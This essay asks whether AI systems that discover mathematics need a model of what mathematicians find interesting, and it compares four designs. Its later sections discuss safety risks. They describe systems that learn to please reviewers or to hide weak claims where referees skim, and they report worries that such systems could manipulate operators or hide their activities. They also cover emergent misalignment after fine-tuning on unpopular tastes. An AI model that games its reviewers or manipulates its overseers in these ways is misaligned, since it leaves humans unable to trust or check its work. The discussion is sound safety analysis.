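Well-chosen intermediate statements shorten the search enormously when each step allows more than one option, but they are hard to find. With ten options at each step, up to 10¹⁰ statements lie ten steps away from a given statement, and the program must pick a few to try.

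The success of a prover that works from a large library such as Mathlib is not evidence against Gowers, even if the prover seems to avoid this problem. Many of its proofs are short because the library already contains the right lemmas, and people chose those lemmas.

Part of the prediction is a judgment about truth, which a program can make without knowing anything about people. Gowers (2023) argues in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that mathematicians adjust their confidence in a broadly Bayesian way as evidence comes in, and he interprets that confidence as a judgment about whether there is likely to be a reason for the statement. This relies on a "no-miracle" principle, roughly that surprising patterns in mathematics don't hold by coincidence. A program could likewise test a possible lemma on examples to estimate its chance of being true, then use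 that chance and the expected benefit to decide how much effort to spend on it. If a lemma has a 20% chance of working out and would save a million attempts, it is worth up to 200,000 attempts.

The step from promising statements to interesting ones is weaker. A mathematician commenting on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* describes how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. They assembled methods for special cases and learned which tended to work on which cases. They then programmed a computer to search for a division into cases that these methods could probably handle, and revised the division whenever a case failed. This took excellent judgment about what was provable, but it is hard to imagine anyone caring about the individual cases. The agent built by Ota and colleagues also needed a lemma that was of little interest outside its own proof system.

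A strong prover therefore needs to tell useful statements from useless ones. If "interesting" means useful for proving other things, Gowers's argument shows that a powerful prover must have some taste, but not that it must know what people find interesting.

A program could learn this kind of judgment by imitating people. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), which Gowers co-wrote, started from the question of how people think of difficult proofs, and looked ahead to a prover that mathematicians could work with much as they work with each other. But a program can also learn from its own successes, as Minimo did.

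### Useful to a proof, interesting to a community

A statement can be interesting as a means, if it helps prove or construct something else, or interesting to a community, if its members want to know it. The two often coincide, but a program can discover only the first kind of interest by itself.

The unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 2026, involves both. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/5, each has twelve. Four are five spacings away along the grid lines, and because 3² + 4² = 5², another eight are at positions such as three across and four up. With a spacing of 1/√1105, each has 32, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways. The prime factors of 1105 are 5, 13 and 17, which all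 leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

A program rewarded only for finding more unit distances could learn from its own results that such primes are useful, even though the question doesn't mention primes, and it could go much further. According to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, most mathematicians expected an elegant known construction to be essentially the best possible, so they tried to prove the conjecture. The counterexample used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems like the numbers a + b√−5. The essay suggests that experts in that subject would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but they had no particular reason to work on this problem. AI systems cover more fields than a person does, so they may notice more easily that one field is useful to another.

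This kind of interest does not extend to the choice of question. The program would be counting unit distances only because Erdős had asked about them. If its designers had instead rewarded it for pairs of points whose distance has a 7 in the tenth decimal place, the same training would have developed whatever tools that question required.

The program's success also would not show that its final result was worth announcing. The primes and number systems were useful because they led to better arrangements of points. The refutation of the conjecture is the last step, so a program that ranked results only by usefulness would place it below the lemmas that support it.

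To know that the refutation mattered, the program would need some information about mathematicians. In an Epoch AI interview, the mathematician Daniel Litt counts a conjecture as mildly interesting if someone has stated it in print, which means at least one person was really interested in it and, hopefully, someone has spent a few hours thinking about it. The logician Martin Davis goes further in *pathology* (2015), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, where he concludes that the most one can reasonably say is that mathematics is interesting if mathematicians generally find it so.

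Davis admits that this definition makes interest subject to fashion. He has heard that mathematicians in the mid-nineteenth century attached importance to long, intricate calculations of invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when something else changes. Mathematicians still value the concept of an invariant but find the detailed calculations rather boring.

Gowers also thinks a statement's interest is related to objective features of how it fits into existing mathematical knowledge, so that computers could learn to recognize it. This would make the two kinds of interest less different. The predictive success of Gangloff's structural weights supports his view. But people built the existing knowledge, and a system that started from axioms would have a different body of knowledge, in which the same features could pick out different theorems.

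### When usefulness takes centuries to appear

Even interest as a means can be very hard to learn when the benefit comes late. A program might have started work on Fermat's Last Theorem soon after Fermat's death in 1665. Andrew Wiles's proof, completed in the 1990s, uses elliptic curves and modular forms, whose theories took generations of mathematicians to develop. If the program had begun to invent these theories, the work would have had no visible effect on the original problem for a very long time. A program building an equally elaborate but irrelevant theory would have looked just as successful during that time.

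One solution is to train programs on many smaller problems. Developers could take many programs and give each one a set of axioms, a distant theorem to prove and a fixed amount of time. They would keep the programs that succeeded, make random changes to them and repeat the process. This would favour programs whose early exploration later helps them prove theorems, and it would use no data about people.

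However, the mathematician Will Sawin, in another comment on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, expects that developers will eventually train formal provers mainly on synthetic data, and he thinks the provers' taste might depend a lot on how developers construct that data. Training on random theorems from random axioms would probably teach a program which lemmas help to prove random theorems, and these might be quite different from the lemmas that help in number theory.

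Barkeshli and colleagues suggest choosing a broad and natural class of problems instead, such as Diophantine equations, which must be solved in whole numbers. A program would receive an unlimited supply of randomly chosen equations and earn a reward for each one by showing how to find the solutions or proving that finding them is intrinsically hard.

Such a task could lead to some familiar mathematics. Take the equation x² − 7y² = 3. Since 7y² is a multiple of 7, x² would have to leave remainder 3 when divided by 7. But 3 is not a square modulo 7, so the equation has no integer solutions. A program given many equations like this would benefit from recording which numbers are squares modulo each prime, which is what the Legendre symbol does. The program could therefore reach a concept that people value even if its only information about people was its designers' decision to reward it for solving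 equations.

Barkeshli and colleagues describe some tasks as "universally interesting", such as solving equations, classifying all the structures that satisfy a set of axioms, and determining whether a simply defined set is empty, finite or infinite. A few broad tasks like these might generate a good deal of human mathematics. Évariste Galois's invention of group theory is a precedent. He used groups to answer an old question, which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written with roots, although *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?* cites his work as an example of creating mathematics instead of answering a question somebody had posed. Groups were useful for solving equations long before mathematicians studied them for their own sake.

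### Would different minds converge?

If any capable mind would eventually value much the same mathematics, a system could ignore people and still produce work that interests them. In a thought experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues, two groups of mathematicians can't communicate but have access to the same oracle, which can answer very hard mathematical questions. Both groups would learn a great deal very quickly. Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether their bodies of knowledge would be similar or would diverge indefinitely, and they leave the question open.

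Because the oracle removes the difficulty of finding proofs, the groups would differ mainly in what they chose to ask. If their questions diverged, accidents of history would determine much of what a community finds interesting. Even with a perfect account of human psychology, a system would then need to know a particular community's history to predict what that community values. If their questions stayed similar, that would be encouraging for a mathematics-only system but not conclusive, because people in both groups would have similar brains and similar experience of the physical world.

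Barkeshli and colleagues think the most plausible answer lies in between. They compare mathematics with evolution, in which natural selection strongly constrains what can develop but chance events still affect the outcome.

Real mathematicians do converge to some extent. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, Tao and his interviewer, Steven Strogatz, discuss how mathematicians who begin with different values come to agree about what is good. Tao adds that this can take time, since a field may have many applications but an ugly presentation, or be elegant but have few applications so far. But mathematicians read one another's papers and train one another's students, so their agreement doesn't show what they would have concluded separately. Even with this contact, their work can differ greatly. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that Mikhail Gromov and Pierre Deligne, whom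 they consider comparably powerful at producing proofs, overlap little in methods or results.

People debating how soon AI will reach human-level intelligence have discussed a harsher test, in which a system would have to solve more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems without having seen any human proofs, problems or mathematical libraries. The problems would be stated in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, where even the whole numbers have to be constructed from sets. AlphaProof, an earlier system that did well on Olympiad problems, doesn't qualify because it started from a language model and trained on human problems.

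Both sides of this exchange agreed that success would be astonishing. A sceptic about rapid progress thought success would probably mean the system could invent interesting mathematical concepts. He was much less sure what a score of 25% would mean, because some problems need a lot of symbolic manipulation but few new ideas. The person who proposed the test suspected that a fair number of people who expected human-level AI within two or three years would think AI companies could build such a system even sooner if they tried. These people might reason that AlphaZero had already mastered chess without studying human games.

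The sceptic also asked what would count as human mathematics. For example, could the system read papers in which people state and discuss theorems, with the proofs removed? The answer greatly affects whether the system needs a model of people, because the statements alone show what people thought was worth proving, and the discussions often explain why. The language models that solved famous problems in 2026 can't settle the matter, because they learned from human writing.

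Passing the test would be strong evidence that different minds converge on useful concepts, but weaker evidence that they converge on which questions to ask, because people wrote the questions. To test whether they converge on questions, researchers would have to let the system explore before showing it any problems, then compare its own goals with those of mathematicians. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a more ambitious version called MathZero, which would receive only the foundations and have to rediscover all of human mathematics.

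There is some reason to expect an AI mathematician to arrive at the same broad concepts as people. Every computer has limits, and Barkeshli and colleagues argue that even an agent a billion times faster than a person would have to look for mathematics that definitions can shorten. But its limits would differ from ours. One commenter on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* thinks that taste is a way of managing complexity, which machines may not need to manage as people do. Barkeshli and colleagues also remark that a two-page explanation of Wiles's proof might be adequate for a superhuman AI. Such a system could share many of our concepts and still leave out lemmas that people need, or fail to see why anyone would want a simpler proof.

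Whether an AI mathematician needs a model of people depends on what it is for. Barkeshli and colleagues distinguish an AI that makes discoveries by its own standards, and so develops a separate "AI mathematics", from one whose discoveries people find interesting or important. The first kind needs no model of people. Gangloff writes that an agent exploring mathematics must know what humans find interesting if it is to produce something of value, but this is true only if "value" means value to people. Even then, the knowledge could come from people working with the system instead of from a model inside it.

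### Four designs

Designers can supply this knowledge in at least four ways:

| Design | How information about people enters | What the system can't decide | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply every problem | The choice and wording of the problems | Which questions to answer | It leaves good questions unasked and overlooks valuable by-products |
| The system follows an intrinsic measure and people sift the output | Readers' selections after each run | Which results to report | It produces far more dull results than people can read |
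| The system uses a few weights fitted to past choices | The fitted numbers | What its standards should be | It keeps outdated preferences and misjudges unfamiliar kinds of statement |
| The system uses a full language model | The text used in training | Very little | It repeats established opinion and misjudges work unlike what it has read |

An AI system can develop excellent judgment about lemmas and definitions even when people supply every problem. AI has achieved most of its successes in mathematics on problems that people supplied. *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?* lists examples ranging from Olympiad questions to a problem Erdős posed in 1975.

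A system without a model of people would mainly be worse at using its discoveries. A program asked only to prove Szemerédi's theorem might find the lemma about approximating huge networks, use it once and store it among thousands of others. Mathematicians later found many uses for that lemma in other subjects, but the program could have identified its value only if people had also given it problems from those subjects.

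An intrinsic measure gives the system more freedom. Designers of such systems are trying to solve a problem posed by Larry Wos, a pioneer of automated reasoning. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* recounts that he asked what properties would allow a program to find new and interesting theorems, rather than prove existing conjectures. A common approach is to explore an area systematically and hope that some of the resulting theorems are interesting.

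People then have to find the interesting theorems. Suppose one theorem in 10,000 is interesting and a reader can examine 100 a day. The reader will find one interesting theorem every hundred days on average, no matter how fast the system produces theorems. Sorting them beforehand helps only if the measure used roughly matches the reader's judgment. Adjusting the measure until it matches would turn this design into the next one.

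A few fitted weights could do much of this sorting and would let the system run without a reader, but the system could not detect when people changed their minds. Weights fitted when mathematicians admired long calculations of invariants would have kept ranking such calculations highly after opinion changed, until someone refitted the weights. The weights are also specific to a particular community. Gangloff notes that pure mathematics is only one point of view and that scientists value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict. A system for physicists might need different weights, and perhaps different properties to weight.

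A language model could follow such changes by reading recent papers, and it could adapt its choices to different readers. It could also explain why a result matters, which none of the other designs can do without human help. Barkeshli and colleagues consider such explanation an important part of discovery. They describe mathematics as partly "show business", in which a result needs a story to attract other people's attention, and they want multi-agent AI systems to include communication and persuasion.

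Of these designs, the language model is the most capable of choosing problems alone, but it is also the most likely to choose the ones mathematicians would have chosen anyway. It may discard a strange theorem at the start because nothing in its training text suggests that anyone would care. The other designs might produce the same theorem because they have never learned that it is strange, and a reader might then recognize its value.

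Designers can combine these approaches. For instance, a mathematics-only system could generate and prove theorems while a separate program, using weights or a language model, decided which ones to show people. The mathematics-only system would have no model of people as long as the other program's decisions never reached it.

### Information that returns through selection

That condition is hard to meet, because people pass on information about themselves whenever the system learns from their selections. Suppose a mathematician picks the ten best theorems out of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to do this, so the selection can carry up to 78 bits of information. A hundred such selections could carry up to 7,800 bits, while fifteen fitted weights stored at ten bits each contain only 150. A system that began with no knowledge of people could therefore end up with much more information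 about them than the weights would have given it.

The selections have this effect only if they influence what the system does next. When a reader copies ten theorems into a paper and the system receives no record of the choice, it gains no information about people. But it starts to acquire a model of the reader's preferences if developers add those theorems to its library or train it to produce more like them.

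Developers can also pass on information without showing the system any selections. If they train 64 versions with different settings and keep the one whose theorems they like best, their choice carries up to six bits. Repeating this over many generations could produce a system that reliably finds theorems people like, even though it never received data about people. FERMAT's scoring programs evolved in a similar way, with a list of human mathematics in place of the developers' opinions. Ordinary research involves many smaller decisions of this kind, such as stopping a run because its output looks dull or changing a measure that keeps producing trivial results.

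To show that a system found interesting mathematics without a model of people, researchers would therefore have to settle its design, its measure of interest and its practice problems before looking at any results. They would also have to report every version they tried, including those they abandoned because the theorems were boring.

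## What a model of mathematicians contains and what risk it adds

Developers give a system information about people whenever they reward, select or discard its output, so many AI mathematicians will probably end up with some model of people even if no one planned it. How much this matters depends on what the model contains.

### Four levels of content

The possible contents fall roughly into four levels, which reveal more and more about people:

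| Level | What the system can predict | Use outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Structural weights | Which theorems people single out, based on measurements such as proof length | Almost none |
| The canon | Which results mathematicians teach, list and treat as landmarks | Some knowledge of one profession's culture |
| Particular tastes | What a certain group or a named person prefers | Pleasing that group or person |
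| Reader reactions | How readers will respond to a particular way of presenting a result | Persuasion and deception on any subject |

A language model probably has something at every level, but a designer can also build a system that has only structural weights.

The evidence for structural weights is good. For 13 of the 15 properties that Gangloff measured, the 95% interval for the shared weight lies entirely on one side of zero, so the direction of the preference doesn't depend on which files happen to be in Mathlib. The weights would be nearly useless outside mathematics, because a political speech, for example, has no proof or chain of lemmas to measure. Gangloff suggests using the same approach in other sciences, but researchers would have to choose new properties and fit new weights. Because proofs that are long compared with their statements score higher, a system could still pad its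 proofs to raise its score, though a mathematician who read them would see the padding.

Language models appear to have learned the canon, since the judge in the same study did best on curated lists of theorems. Outside mathematics, this knowledge shows which achievements mathematicians are proud of. Within mathematics, a system could use it to make an ordinary result sound important by comparing the result to a landmark. A designer could give a mathematics-only system a thousand landmark theorems as formal statements, without names, dates or commentary. A language model learns about the same theorems from text that also covers the people who proved them, their rivalries and their prizes.

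The evidence that systems can learn particular tastes is weaker. Fan and colleagues tested how well their method predicted the choices of seven quantum researchers, using ten new comparisons from each. A prediction counted as correct only if the system chose the proposal the researcher preferred both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. Comparisons the researcher felt sure about counted for more.

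| What the system used | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, shown the researcher's 15 earlier comparisons | 0.479 |
| Model of researchers in general | 0.680 |
| The general model with weights adjusted to the researcher | 0.679 |
| The general model with adjusted weights and personal rules | 0.693 |

Personal information raised the score by only 0.013, or about one extra correct answer across all 70 test comparisons. The model of researchers in general learned from the preferences of a panel of language models, not from a survey of scientists. Some researchers clearly had opposite tastes, but the experiment is weak evidence that a system can learn much about a person's taste from 15 answers.

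Gangloff proposes that a program exploring mathematics start with the shared weights and add a small adjustment for the person or community it works for. This would make the program more helpful to an algebraist with unusual interests. It would also help it get a paper past a particular editor. The editor's preferences would be of little use for anything else, but a designer could apply much the same method to pairs of advertisements.

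### Reader reactions and "show business"

A model of reader reactions might predict, as good authors do all the time, that a referee will lose interest if the main theorem comes on page nine, or that she will skip a lemma that looks routine.

Some systems can already predict how readers will receive research. Tong and colleagues trained models only on citation counts, but the models also got better at predicting other measures of success. Their best model became more accurate at predicting which of two machine-learning conference submissions had higher review scores (from 76.8% to 88.5%) and which of two papers attracted more attention online (from 78.1% to 86.3%). The models saw only titles and abstracts, so they could have responded to the presentation as well as the research.

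Fan and colleagues measured reactions more directly. Twenty researchers in four fields used a system for exploring research proposals, without knowing which of two methods had suggested each one. A proposal scored 0 if the researcher ignored it, 1 if they inspected it, 2 if they refined it and 3 if they adopted it. When the methods chose different proposals, the taste model's choices scored 0.125 points higher on average than those of a language model that just read the researcher's history. The taste model's choices also scored higher in 68% of the comparisons that were not tied.

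Neither experiment isolated this kind of knowledge, because neither changed the presentation while keeping the research the same. An experimenter could write five introductions to one theorem, ask a model to predict which one referees will like best, and then show all five to referees to check the prediction.

Barkeshli and colleagues want AI systems to learn persuasion because they see mathematics as "part show business". The remark comes from a passage praising wishful thinking, in which mathematicians hope a statement is true and admire its beauty before trying to prove it. Their recommendation is about what to build, so it isn't evidence that existing systems can persuade mathematicians.

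There is a good case for the recommendation. Thurston's papers on foliations helped drive mathematicians out of the field because few people had the background to read them, and a machine that published 10,000 correct theorems with no commentary would probably do more harm. But an introduction can persuade readers that a result matters without explaining the idea well enough for them to do something new with it. Designers could reward explanation by testing whether readers can solve a new exercise afterwards. If designers reward persuasion instead, the system has an incentive to learn which claims readers don't check.

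Persuasion also makes it harder to meet one of Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria, that independent evidence should support a system's choice of discoveries. They propose tracking citations to measure how much people later use concepts that an AI discovered. If the AI is good at attracting attention, those citations partly measure that skill. When the audience is other AI agents, the ideas that spread may simply be the ones that agents argued for best.

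The same essay considers an even broader model of humans, which AIs could fully acquire only by growing up in our physical world. An AI with that model would know far more about people than it needs to rank theorems.

### Less independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish between what people want on reflection and what they approve of with limited time and information. They use "human models" to mean models of what people approve of. Their main example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People first test it on data from invented cities, and its designs look sensible. If the AI has no model of people, this is fairly good evidence that the designs are sensible. If it has learned what people approve of, some designs may look good only because they match what reviewers like to see.

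They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. The student's marks go up but become a worse measure of what the student knows. In the same way, human reviewers are no longer an independent check on a system that has learned to predict them.

Avoiding human models doesn't fully remove this problem. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the developers adjust the system and try again, and they may eventually produce a version whose flaws nobody notices. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure toward hidden flaws than optimization inside the system. A team might rebuild its system twenty times, while a training process could check millions of outputs against a model of what the team likes.

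This example, with invented numbers, applies the argument to mathematical taste. A system produces 1,000 correct results, of which 100 are valuable and 900 are worthless. Reviewers approve 80% of the valuable results and 10% of the worthless ones. After developers tune the system to please the reviewers, the reviewers approve 50% of the worthless results.

| | Valuable results approved | Worthless results approved | Chance that an approved result is valuable |
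|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80 | 90 | 80/170 = 47% |
| After tuning | 80 | 450 | 80/530 = 15% |

Without review, a result has a 10% chance of being valuable. An approved result used to have a 47% chance, but after tuning it has only a 15% chance. The reviewers may not notice, because the number of approved results has tripled and the system seems to have improved.

A second reviewer helps much less after tuning. If two reviewers make independent errors and both approve a result, the chance that it is valuable is 88% (64/73) before tuning and 22% (64/289) afterwards. If the same attractive introduction misleads both reviewers, the second opinion may add nothing.

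All 1,000 results are still correct, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter how well the paper reads. But the reviewers have lost evidence of the results' value. They would also have to check definitions carefully, since experts must confirm that a formal theorem means what the paper claims. A system that had learned which definitions experts skim could weaken one of those.

Much judgment is left after a proof checker has finished. *MathlibLemma* (2026) reports that its system produced 1,506 proofs of routine lemmas that passed both Lean and a screen for cheating. To avoid overburdening the volunteers who run the Mathlib library, the researchers submitted only six of the lemmas, after tidying the names and proofs by hand. Reviewers had to consider whether each lemma was redundant, whether it was general enough and where it belonged. One lemma that Mathlib accepted, useful to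 have in a library but hardly a discovery, states that a standard bound on growth, the Grönwall bound, never decreases with time under certain assumptions.

Tong and colleagues provide a real example of tuning a system to a judge's preferences. They trained a language model to propose research ideas that their citation predictor would prefer. Three other language models compared its ideas with those it had produced before training and preferred the new ones 81.5% of the time. But when the researchers used a judge with no training on citations as the reward, the figure was still 73.0%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to produce ideas that language models prefer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally, so the win rate could overstate the ideas' value.

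Even if mathematics is interesting whenever mathematicians generally find it so, as Davis suggested, a system that pleases them at first can still produce worthless results. Mathematicians change their minds as they work with a result, and a paper that impresses an editor in an afternoon may turn out to lead nowhere. A model of their taste can therefore go wrong if it is fitted to first impressions.

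### Manipulation and bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system could act outside its task by breaking into secure computers, hiding its activities or manipulating its operators. A good psychological model would make all of this easier, because the system could use it to infer what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them.

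The danger of modelling taste depends heavily on the level. Structural weights contain nothing about how people make mistakes. Knowledge of the canon could help a system exaggerate, and knowledge of particular tastes could help it choose a sympathetic editor. A model of reader reactions is the most useful for manipulation. Suppose a system predicts that a referee will skip any paragraph that begins "by a standard argument". A helpful system will write the argument out in full, while one that seeks approval at any cost will put its weakest claim there. The kernel would catch a false step in a formal proof, but not a false claim about what the theorem means for the field.

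They argue that what a system does when it has a bug depends partly on what it knows. In their toy example, programmers accidentally reverse the sign of a system's objective, so it pursues the opposite of what they intended. A system meant to find short proofs would then look for long ones, which would waste computing power but do little other harm. A system with reversed structural weights would collect shallow theorems. But a system meant to help readers understand mathematics would use what it knows about them to try to confuse them as much as it could.

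Critics of this argument doubt that developers would give a powerful general-purpose optimizer a fixed goal that nobody could correct. But something similar to reversed taste has happened in experiments on language models. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples in which a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant expresses an unpopular preference, for instance in music or architecture. The examples contained nothing obviously harmful. The model then gave misaligned answers, which conflict with the good behaviour its developers want, to 15.9% of a standard set of questions unrelated to taste. Training on popular preferences had a notably smaller effect.

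Woodruff noticed that models trained on lies or medical disinformation also tend to express unpopular tastes. This may be because a language model associates bad taste with bad character, so training it to express one brings out the other.

Many unusual kinds of training data may have this effect, though, not only data about taste. *Position* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which 54 of 918 coherent answers, or 5.9%, were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences. Training on scatological preferences gave 4.5%, and the paper compares these figures with an earlier result of 4.0% for deliberately harmful code. Still, developers who train a language model on an eccentric mathematician's dislikes should check how it behaves elsewhere, since it carries a risk that a weighted sum of proof lengths does not.

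Kumar and Garrabrant raise further concerns that hardly apply to taste. If a system truly cared about human values, somebody might threaten those values to control it, but it is hard to see who would gain by threatening a system's mathematical preferences in the same way. They also suggest that a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, or might contain something that pursues its own goals, but a model of taste with fifteen weights seems far too simple for either.

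They conclude that designers should decide early whether to use human models, because such models are worth building only if they are built very well. Structural weights look like an exception, because they are a crude human model that still sorts usefully and they give a system almost no information it could use against people.

### What a system gives up without human models

The main objection to avoiding human models is that it also gives up much of the human oversight that could make a system safe. Developers can reward a system for its results alone or also for how it reached them. In mathematics, rewarding results alone can mean rewarding any proof the kernel accepts, which teaches the system very little about people. If mathematicians also read the system's reasoning and reward the steps they find sensible, the system learns much more about their judgment.

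A safety researcher who debated the proposal with its supporters accepted this point but thought oversight was worth the added risk. A system that learns only from results may develop ways of reasoning that nobody understands, and people would have fewer chances to correct them. The researcher also agreed that modeling people makes audits less independent, but considered this a much smaller problem than failing to train the system properly.

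Whether people comment on the system's reasoning matters more for some tasks than for others. Selling things already requires a lot of knowledge about people, so such comments would add little. In physics or mathematics, they could supply most of what the system learns about people. Finding interesting theorems is a mixed case, because the kernel can check the proofs but can't judge whether the theorems are interesting. A developer could therefore give human feedback only to the part of the system that selects theorems, not the part that proves them.

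Developers could also read a system's reasoning without using their reactions to train it. They would still pass on some information by choosing which version to keep, and they would lose a direct way to correct bad habits.

Supporters of avoiding human models have since added an argument that Kumar and Garrabrant's essay did not make, which is that it may be easier to check whether a system is reasoning about people at all than to check why. An author has to predict where readers will get lost to write either a clear paper or a misleading one. An inspector who finds this prediction inside a system can't tell from the prediction alone which kind of paper the system is using it to write. But if the system was not supposed to model readers, finding the prediction is already a warning.

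This favours structural weights over a language model, provided the system has only those weights. It also depends on having tools that can recognize reasoning about people inside a system, which may take an unfamiliar form.

A system's ignorance of people may not protect us if the system is extremely capable, either. If a mathematics-only system had goals that more computing power would help it achieve, it would have a reason to learn about the world outside its proofs, including its operators. The researcher who defended oversight therefore thought that keeping a system away from human affairs was safer if the system was somewhat smarter than people, but more frightening if it was vastly smarter.

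### Does taste help to predict people elsewhere?

Much of the disagreement would matter less if models of taste could predict only taste. Aesthetic preferences seem very far from a working model of human beliefs and weaknesses. A program can learn that an editor likes short proofs without being able to predict her political beliefs, whom she trusts or how she reacts to flattery. Gangloff sees no direct harm to society from the work on interestingness beyond the general risks of automated research tools.

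An experiment on language models gives a reason for caution. In an introduction to an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes how Evans's team added 90 innocuous, non-political facts about one person, such as his favourite composer, to a model's training data. The model inferred that the facts described Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, although the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit.

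The model must already have known a lot about Hitler, so the 90 facts mainly determined which of that knowledge it used. A language model might likewise recognize a famous mathematician from their tastes and then draw on interviews, letters and obituaries it had read. It would have much less to draw on for an obscure referee, and a system trained only on formal mathematics would have no such material. The risk from knowing someone's taste therefore depends on what else the system knows.

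Researchers could test whether learning mathematical taste improves a model's other knowledge of people by training two copies of one language model. One copy would learn to predict which of two theorems mathematicians prefer. The other would learn to compare the same theorems on something that involves no preferences, such as which has the longer proof. Both copies would then predict how people behave outside research, for instance which false news story readers will believe, which argument will change a voter's mind or which mistake a proofreader will miss.

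If the copy trained on taste did clearly better, the arguments about manipulation would apply even to systems that had learned only what mathematicians like. Equal results would support the view that taste is mostly harmless. Repeating the experiment with the canon, with named people's preferences and with reactions to different introductions would show at which level the risk begins.

The second copy matters because training can improve a model's answers without teaching it anything about people. Tong and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation. A model that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. Before training, their smallest model got 1.6% on review scores, so it must usually have changed its answer when the order changed. After training on citations, it got 73.7%. Some of that gain must have come from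 learning to answer consistently, which it could have learned by comparing almost anything.

The test would also need many questions. If each copy answered a separate set of 1,000 questions and they scored 60% and 62%, the difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind. In the closest work, Tong and colleagues found that training on citations improves predictions of review scores and online attention. In a related experiment, they trained models only on computer science papers, and the best model's accuracy on physics papers rose from 60.3% to 79.1%. Both results are evidence that some knowledge of what researchers value carries over between fields and between measures of success. But all of these predictions are about papers, and even online attention to a paper is a reaction to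 research.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether tastes learned from quantum proposals help to rank proposals in other fields. Their method won 58% of untied comparisons against a language model that only read the user's history, compared with 67% within quantum research. However, the users in this test were simulated, so the test measured how well one program predicted another. Woodruff's experiment went beyond research, but it measured how training on tastes changes a model's behaviour, not whether the model becomes better at predicting people.
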